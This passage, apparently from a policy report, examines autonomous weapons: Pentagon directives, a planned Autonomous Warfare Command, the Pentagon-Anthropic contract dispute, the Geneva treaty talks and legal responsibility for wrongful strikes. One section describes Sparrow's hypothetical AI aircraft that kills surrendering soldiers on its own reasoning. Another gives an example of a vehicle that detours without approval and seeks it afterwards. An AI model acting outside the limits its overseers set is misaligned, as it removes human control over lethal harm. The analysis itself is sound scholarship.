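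Horowitz told NOTUS that the revision was less of a concern, because the military can be trusted to put reliability first. His confidence seems more justified for friendly fire, which an army notices and badly wants to prevent, than for foreign civilian deaths, which it may never hear about.

The deadline passed on 3 September. As of early December, no revised directive appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell what, if anything, changed. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the revision without publishing it. NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex, which could contain some of the details.

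Congress could settle part of this by law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June. It would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", which goes further than making judgement possible. Weapons would have to allow supervision, let operators intervene or stop an attack, include a fail-safe for manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. The bill would also write the senior review into law, set up a database of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

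NOTUS complains that the bill doesn't detail what human judgement would look like, while Liang describes the bill as elaborating on the principle. Both descriptions are fair, because the bill lists features the machine must have but doesn't specify what the person must know, or whether it is enough to have judged a type of target and an area. The House of Representatives' version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. When Liang wrote in the summer, it was uncertain whether the Senate's provisions would become law.

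### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Several parts of the Pentagon now share responsibility for autonomous weapons. Under the directive, the armed services and Special Operations Command develop the weapons, write doctrine for them, certify operators, arrange legal reviews and request senior approval. The combatant commanders, who run operations in a region such as the Middle East or in a field such as special operations, then use the weapons within the terms of that approval. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports a July memo in which Hegseth ordered that a single manager oversee all unmanned offensive and defensive systems.

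On 30 September Hegseth went further and announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a four-star officer would lead it and that it would have "service-like authorities", a term that suggests powers normally held by the Army, Navy or Air Force, such as buying equipment. Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" and move decisions and money closer to frontline units.

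A temporary team, Project Agincourt, has a year to prepare the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes the team's one-page plan of 30 November. The team was to send guidance to the forces by 4 December. It aims to discuss the new powers with Congress by the end of the year and to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. The command should reach initial operational capability, the point at which it can begin work, by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but under the plan the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act.

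The memo also reports that the command's mission has official approval. The command is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by working with the forces and industry to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, and to "deliver persistent combat power, while winning the cost exchange". Winning the cost exchange means making the enemy spend more to stop a drone than the drone costs. The mission statement does not mention human judgement or who would approve attacks.

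The Senate's defence bill proposes a similar command with a narrower combat role. The command would train forces and develop doctrine, but the other combatant commands would use its weapons in combat, so a regional commander would still approve attacks. If the Pentagon's version fights under its own commander, one headquarters could choose the software, write the doctrine, certify the operators and authorise the strikes.

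Special Operations Command already combines many of these roles. Combining them would let a complaint from the front about a faulty recognition model reach a commander who can pay to correct it, but the same commander would also decide whether a weapon was ready while under pressure to use it. Somebody outside the command would need to check that decision. The Pentagon's office for operational testing is an obvious candidate, but Liang reports that this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

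### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

AI suppliers can also limit what commanders may delegate by writing restrictions into their contracts. According to Liang, Hegseth ordered a new policy on 9 January 2026 requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, including labelling it a supply-chain risk.

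The democratic argument for the Pentagon's demand is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither soldiers nor voters choose a supplier's terms of use. A commander also needs to know before a battle that the software will still be available during it.

However, a contract that allows "any lawful use" could allow a fully autonomous weapon, because no American statute or Pentagon directive requires a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives. A supplier may also know better than its customer how often its model makes mistakes, which is a good reason to listen to its warnings, though not necessarily to give it a veto.

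The Pentagon's position has since become national policy. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered agencies to make sure no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum doesn't name Anthropic. American forces reportedly used Claude in the Iran campaign during the dispute.

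If Congress required a person to select each target, "any lawful use" would already exclude fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic would have less need for its own clause. The dispute was partly about who should set this limit, since the law does not.

### What other countries reserve for people

Britain, Ukraine, Russia, China and Israel all accept some form of human control, but they differ over which decisions it covers and at which level of command. What their forces reportedly do doesn't always match their policies.

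| Country | What a person must decide, under stated policy | Level of command | Reported practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Either whether to stop attacks under way or what limits to set beforehand | Depends on the weapon | Phalanx guns can fire automatically within parameters that people set |
| Ukraine | Whether to attack; the rules prohibit fully autonomous operation | Tactical | Commanders normally approve attacks, but a drone maker describes a test in which drones chose their targets |
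| Russia | Each state should choose its own form of control | Not specified | Captured drones carried software for selecting targets and no antenna for contact with an operator |
| China | People must be able to suspend the weapon | Not specified | Little is public |
| Israel | Whether each target that software proposes is valid | Mostly operational | Intelligence officers described reviews lasting seconds, but the military denies the central claims |

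Britain's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This resembles the American standard, and the policy accepts that people can exercise control by setting a weapon's limits in advance. Britain also says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. The two positions are consistent only if a weapon working within preset limits doesn't count as fully autonomous. Britain reasoned in much the same way about the Phalanx in 2018.

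In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five features: they are lethal, they operate without human control throughout the process, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they can evolve beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, the proposal is less strict than it sounds, because adding an off switch would make a weapon acceptable. For example, a drone that searched for soldiers by itself could be allowed as long as somebody could recall it.

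Of the five, Ukraine comes closest to requiring a person to approve each attack. It does so despite heavy jamming, which shows that such a rule is possible in a major war, although some Ukrainian manufacturers want the government to relax it. Russia has told the UN talks that each state should decide what counts as human control, and its forces have gone further in letting drones choose targets. Its stated policy is so loose that the use of drones in the Zaporizhzhia attack may not have violated it.

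Israel's assurances about Lavender place the human decision at a different level of command, with analysts at a headquarters. They don't cover the last step of an attack, which a Harpy carries out without human confirmation. Ukraine's rule has the opposite gap, since a crew may approve every attack while relying on a shared map whose entries nobody has checked. A policy that requires a human decision at only one level can therefore leave the rest of the targeting cycle to software.

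### The Geneva review conference

States tried to agree on common limits in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so one member can block a decision. Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, stopped the members from starting formal negotiations on a binding treaty.

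A bloc of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the call for a legally binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. If all 98 are members of the treaty, they make up about 77% of its membership, enough to win almost any vote. Most governments argued that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and raised procedural objections.

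The members settled for a mandate under which the UN expert group on autonomous weapons will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC said it "regrets" the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted.

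Leaving the legal force undecided kept the United States and Russia in the talks, and their participation may matter more than a treaty they would ignore. But it also encourages weak drafting, because a government that fears the text might become binding has a reason to remove anything it would not want to obey, and one that expects a voluntary framework has little reason to fight over details. This may already have happened. In September, *США та росія послабили правила для бойового ШІ* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, blamed the United States and Russia for weakening the draft rules, which no longer require a person to check the target before a strike.

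The same states can object again in 2028. The alternative is to negotiate outside the convention, as supporters of the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did. That avoids the consensus rule, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither ban. An autonomous weapons treaty without those three countries would bind its members and might stigmatize the weapons, but it would not restrain some of the forces most likely to use them.

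### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want it to have two tiers, one banning certain autonomous weapons and the other allowing the rest under conditions. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, for instance, want a treaty that "prohibits and regulates" autonomous weapons.

Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed fairly detailed rules in two tiers. The first would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, and those that target people. The second would limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, restrict the area, duration and scale of their use, keep them away from places where civilians are present, and require human supervision with the ability to intervene in time. The ban would cover the ten quadcopters that reportedly hunted soldiers near Bakhmut. A Phalanx defending a ship at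 sea would fall into the second tier and could probably stay in service.

Other governments would ban only weapons that cannot comply with existing humanitarian law. This first tier would add little, because using such weapons is already illegal. A state can therefore support a two-tier approach in principle and still oppose most of what the ICRC wants.

Policy is easy to change, which is one reason to put a minimum level of human involvement into law. The Pentagon removed its explicit rule on lost communications in 2023 without needing a vote in Congress, and it now has to reconsider the whole directive every year. A shared legal minimum could also reduce the pressure armies feel to delegate more because they expect their enemies to. The directive's requirement of "appropriate" judgement also excludes so little that it is hard to say what would violate it.

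The first military objection is that nobody can supervise some weapons. Horowitz reports that the American government has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons don't meet, let alone unguided ones. The Senate's bill could have the same problem. Read literally, its requirement that operators be able to intervene would ban Horowitz's air-to-air missile, because nobody can recall it after launch. The ban would apply even if the missile could tell a bomber from an airliner more reliably than a tired pilot can.

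Speed is another objection, since a crew can't approve each shot during a large missile attack. Rules may also fall behind the technology. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy can be outdated within six months. That is a good argument against writing a particular sensor or confidence score into law, but a weaker one against a rule about what people must decide, because better sensors don't change who gave the order.

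A minimum standard of human control that required the power to intervene until impact would ban some weapons that seem fairly safe, while one that any earlier human decision could satisfy would ban almost nothing. A more workable standard would specify what someone must judge before launch. It could require a named commander to approve the type of target, the area and the hours for each mission, using a recent estimate of how many civilians are in the area. The weapon would have to record what it selected and could not search for people. Under this rule, a commander could still fire an anti-ship missile into a closed stretch of sea or send a Harpy after the radars of a known air defence site.

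In a war like Ukraine's, where infantry are often the target and jamming cuts the link between drones and their operators, an army that obeyed a ban on autonomous attacks on people might lose soldiers whom a drone hunting by itself could have protected. Piloted drones on fibre-optic cables could do only some of the same work. Governments that value that protection more than they fear mistaken attacks on people will oppose the ban, however it is worded.

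Any such treaty would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell what a drone's software does by looking at the drone, and an army could change the software after they left. Access to the software and to records of its use would help, but few armies would show an enemy how their weapons recognise a target.

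## Who is responsible for a strike

The law of armed conflict places duties on people, even when a machine selects the target. In its June 2026 draft, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons wrote that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", as Sari notes. The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have also affirmed that these weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). So if an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, some person or government has to answer for it, but it is much harder to determine which one.

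### Distinction, precautions and proportionality

Three duties apply to every attack. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. The duty to take precautions requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check the target, limit civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

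How far a commander can apply the rule of distinction in advance depends on the target. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) separates objects that are military by nature, such as warships, from those that become targets through their use. A warship will almost certainly still be a lawful target in six hours, but a civilian lorry that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers is a lawful target only while it carries them.

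Whether a person is a lawful target can change within seconds and may depend on motive. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base is a lawful target during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, but remains protected if the aim is to sell them for personal gain. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. An army that used large numbers of weapons unable to recognise surrender or wounds might also break the ban on denying quarter, that is, on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

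Some precautions, such as choosing the weapon and warning civilians, come before launch, but the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues afterwards. The ICRC argues that a self-deactivation feature does not fulfil this duty by itself, and that the rules may require a commander to choose a different weapon if that would let someone intervene and spare civilians. Sari agrees that people must check the target where this is feasible and they would do it better than a machine. But if waiting for them would mean losing nearly all the military advantage, Sari thinks a sufficiently capable machine may do the whole check.

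Proportionality is the hardest duty to meet in advance because both the military advantage of a strike and the expected harm to civilians can change. Destroying a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a city could justify some risk to people nearby. Once the launcher has fired its rockets and broken down beside a block of flats, it still matches the same target profile, but the advantage of destroying it has fallen and the expected harm has risen.

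The ICRC holds that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, so that person must judge every strike it could make over the whole area and period in which it operates. But if Sari is right that nobody can complete this judgment before launch, and if only people may make it, then no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which the ICRC does not claim.

Sari's legal argument is stronger, but the ICRC's practical advice is sound. A commander can judge proportionality in advance by keeping the expected civilian harm close to zero. If there are no civilians or civilian objects in the area, almost any military advantage is enough to make a strike proportionate. On a public road, part of the judgement has to wait until the weapon has found a target.

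### One wrongful attack

Suppose a munition searches a stretch of road for rocket launchers, attacks a farm lorry carrying irrigation pipes, and kills the six workers on board. An inquiry finds that five people contributed:

- **The developer** retrained the recognition model and found that it now mistook 4% of pipe lorries for launchers, up from 1%. The developer reported this in an annex.
- **The official** approved the update because the model's overall error rate had fallen.
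- **The headquarters planner** chose the road using an old traffic count, which predicted 5 pipe lorries during the mission. Farmers had since begun planting, and there were 40.
- **The launching officer** stayed within the limits, having read only a summary that described civilian traffic as light.
- **The supervisor** had 20 seconds to veto the attack but was busy with other proposals and never saw it.

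If the munition sees each lorry once and finds no launcher first, the chance that it attacks a pipe lorry is:

| Pipe lorries on the road | Old model (1% error) | New model (4% error) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 18% |
| 40 | 33% | 80% |

The planner thought the mission belonged in the top left cell, but it belonged in the bottom right. The developer knew the error rate, and anyone watching the road could have counted the lorries, but nobody was assigned to combine the two numbers.

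The duty to take precautions falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At the conference that drafted the rule in the 1970s, Switzerland and Austria argued that this could only mean senior commanders. Sari finds that states now read the phrase more broadly. The British manual, for example, includes anyone with discretion over how an attack is carried out, down to a single soldier.

Breaking that duty is not necessarily a crime. Under Additional Protocol I, the most serious crimes of this kind involve wilfully attacking civilians, or launching an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. Some international judges have ruled that recklessness is enough for the first of these crimes, but ordinary carelessness is not.

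| Person | Did this person plan or decide on the attack? | What would make it a crime | Likely result on these facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Normally not | Knowingly helping someone attack civilians | No crime, since the developer reported the fault |
| Official | Arguably | Approving the model in the knowledge that it would be used to attack civilians | Discipline for ignoring the annex |
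| Headquarters planner | Yes | Knowing that the weapon would hit civilians on that road | A probable breach of the duty of precautions, but no crime |
| Launching officer | Yes | Launching with that knowledge or, for some judges, recklessly | Depends on what the officer should have asked |
| Supervisor | Yes, if the veto was usable | Recognising the lorry as civilian and letting the attack go ahead | Little blame, because others set the workload |

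The case against the planner is the clearest, because a new count was feasible and would have changed the decision. There is also a case against the launching officer, because the ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon without knowing whether anything other than enemy vehicles could trigger it. Six people died in an attack that a competent headquarters would not have made, but a prosecutor would still struggle to convict any of the five.

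Suing the manufacturer may not help victims' families. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, relatives sued the United States and companies that had built the ship's Aegis system. An American appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat.

### Command responsibility

Commanders can also be guilty of crimes they did not order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is liable if subordinates under the commander's effective control commit a crime and the commander knew or had reason to know about it but failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

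The doctrine of command responsibility is hard to apply when the "subordinate" is a munition. A war crime requires a guilty state of mind, which a munition doesn't have, so the subordinate has committed no crime for the commander to answer for. A soldier who boasts about shooting prisoners gives a commander reason to act, but every recognition model has an error rate, so it is unclear what would count as a warning. A commander can withdraw faulty software, which may prevent further attacks, but this doesn't punish anyone for an attack that has already happened.

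The simpler approach is to treat the munition as a weapon and hold the person who launches it directly responsible, as with artillery. That works for weapons now in service, but it doesn't cover superiors who merely failed to act. They can still be held responsible under the doctrine of command responsibility if a human subordinate committed a crime, for instance if an officer deliberately launched munitions at civilian traffic and commanders at headquarters ignored the reports.

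A second attack would be easier to prosecute than the first, because a commander who sends the same software over the same road after the inquiry has reported can no longer plead ignorance. A force therefore has a reason not to investigate the first attack, even though states have a legal duty to prevent and suppress violations. Researchers from SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, wrote for the ICRC (2023) that the debate on autonomous weapons had covered this duty only superficially.

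A state can be liable even if no individual is guilty. SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* examines state responsibility alongside individual criminal responsibility. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. A state can also pay without accepting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, which a US warship had shot down in 1988.

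### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem goes deeper than gaps in criminal law. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because it calculates that guarding them would cost too much. Nothing has malfunctioned. Sparrow asks whom we should try for the war crime, and argues as follows:

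1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise we treat our enemies "like vermin".
2. The programmers are not responsible, unless they were negligent, because an autonomous machine can make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible either, because the officer's orders influence the machine's choices but do not determine them.
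4. The machine is not responsible, because holding it responsible would require being able to punish it, and it cannot suffer in the way that punishment requires.
5. Nobody can therefore justly be held responsible, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are autonomous enough that their commanders don't fully control them, but don't understand enough to be responsible for what they do.

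The argument is valid if "autonomous" means what Sparrow means by it, a machine that acts for reasons of its own. Sparrow accepts that existing weapons are more like artillery that may miss. The munition that hit the lorry had no reasons of its own and only matched an image to a profile with a high score, so the main argument doesn't cover that attack. An AI agent that planned its own missions would come closer to Sparrow's definition. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the same journal, rejects even this version of the argument as incoherent. On this view, a machine that made genuine decisions would be responsible for them, and people are responsible for what any other machine does.

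Armed forces usually respond to the third premise by saying that the commander who launches the weapon accepts the risk. An artillery officer, for example, is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, even though the officer can't control the wind. Sparrow argues that holding the commander responsible becomes unfair as machines gain autonomy, because the commander would take the blame for choices that someone or something else made.

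That answer is less convincing than the argument it defends. The officer can't control what the machine chooses, but does control whether to launch it. An officer who knew the risk can fairly be blamed for taking it, and one who had no idea what the machine might do was reckless to launch it. Blaming the officer is unfair only if the officer asked the right questions and got false answers, in which case the blame belongs to whoever gave them.

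The other common reply is that the state remains liable. This partly satisfies Sparrow's first premise, because the state can compensate the families and explain what happened. But Sparrow thinks relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were, and they learn neither from a payment without an admission. Reed argues in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* for a mechanism that can assign accountability.

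In the lorry attack, several people were partly at fault, but none enough to be convicted. An army could reduce that problem by making one named officer responsible for estimating, before each launch, the number of wrong attacks. If that officer skipped the estimate, the families and the courts would at least know whose failure it was.

### Meaningful human control or meaningful human command?

Campaigners and many governments want "meaningful human control" over each attack. Eklund's *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* finds common elements in the competing definitions of this phrase, including understanding the weapon and its surroundings, predictability, supervision with the ability to intervene, and accountability.

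The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more precise account of control in 2018, with two conditions. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the "tracing" condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and recognised that others could rightly hold them responsible for it. Neither condition requires someone to watch every attack. The account treats control as a property of the whole system, including its designers, so it is compatible with Ekelhof's idea of distributed control.

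Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace control with "meaningful human command". Devitt had earlier used the phrase for advance directives, but Hepworth and Assaad's version extends mission command to machines and has the commander also state how much risk is acceptable. They argue that constant supervision sacrifices the speed of autonomy and creates radio links that the enemy can attack. Under their proposal, the commander keeps authority over the mission, and accountability rests on the whole unit's controls and norms rather than on one person's ability to override the machine.

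In a worked example of a medical evacuation, an uncrewed vehicle carrying a wounded soldier must consult the commander about any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour, and the commander approves it afterwards.

Acting first and seeking approval later is a poor model for a weapon, though it is sensible for an ambulance, where waiting could kill the patient. If a munition followed a lorry beyond its permitted area because it couldn't contact anyone, later approval would not undo the deaths it caused.

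The proposals would treat the lorry mission differently:

| Standard | Would it permit the mission? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Control through a supervisor | No | The supervisor had no real chance to intervene |
| Tracking and tracing | No | The software responded to shape, not to whether the lorry was military, and nobody understood the combined risk |
| Devitt's advance directive | No | The commander lacked facts needed to foresee the result |
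| Hepworth and colleagues' human command | Possibly | The munition stayed within its limits, but the unit would have to show that its testing covered this traffic |

Tracking and tracing seems the best of these standards because it identifies what went wrong without banning every weapon that nobody can recall after launch. It could allow an anti-ship missile in a closed stretch of sea, for example. But the term "relevant reasons" is vague. A commander who cares only about destroying launchers might say that the software tracked the commander's reasons well enough, so the standard has to include the reasons the law requires commanders to consider.

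### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons could treat civilians more humanely than soldiers do. Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and revenge, and a frightened soldier at a checkpoint may fire on a family car that fails to stop. A machine doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait for better evidence, even if it might be destroyed. Arkin cites an American military survey from Iraq in 2006, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

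The comparison with actual soldiers is fair, since no army has ideal ones. But most of the benefit comes from removing people from danger, which doesn't require the machine to choose the target. A pilot controlling a drone from several kilometres away can also accept losing it. Arkin's argument therefore supports remote control about as well as autonomy, except where nobody can maintain a link or where pilots are too tired or too slow.

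Autonomous weapons do not feel the fear and anger that cause some war crimes, but they also lack the reluctance to kill that prevents others. A commander could use them to carry out a massacre without having to persuade soldiers to take part. Software could block strikes on some unlawful targets, but the same commander might control the software. Whether autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians overall therefore depends partly on who commands them.

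### Is it wrong even when the machine is accurate?

Many people would object to letting a machine decide whom to kill even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that moral judgement can't be reduced to rules and that a machine can't act for the right reasons. Another objection is that killing this way shows less respect for the enemy, because a soldier who decides to shoot at least recognises that there is a person there, while a munition only detects a shape.

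Sparrow develops the idea of respect in *Robots and Respect*, a later and more cautious article than *Killer Robots*. Sparrow concedes there that none of the practical criticisms shows that autonomous weapons are inherently incapable of discrimination, and that the case for calling them evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still finds this case strong enough to support a ban.

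The best reply is that ordinary weapons fail the same test. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) calls the distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory". An artillery crew firing at map coordinates doesn't recognise anyone as an individual, and neither does a pilot bombing a compound through cloud. If those attacks can show enough respect because somebody judged the target beforehand, an autonomous attack within narrow limits might too.

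This reply works well for a missile sent against a warship but less well for a drone that hunts for soldiers, because nobody has judged the particular people the drone kills, and one of them may be trying to surrender. The objection is therefore a stronger case against some uses of autonomous weapons than against all of them.

Refusing those uses could lead to more civilian deaths. If piloted drones killed three civilians in every hundred attacks and autonomous ones killed two, insisting on a pilot would mean one more civilian death per hundred attacks. Someone who thinks that killing without judgement is always wrong has to accept that extra death or show that the figures would be different in a real war. States have sometimes put a moral limit ahead of military usefulness. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, even though the lasers were not meant to kill and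 no army had yet used them on the battlefield.
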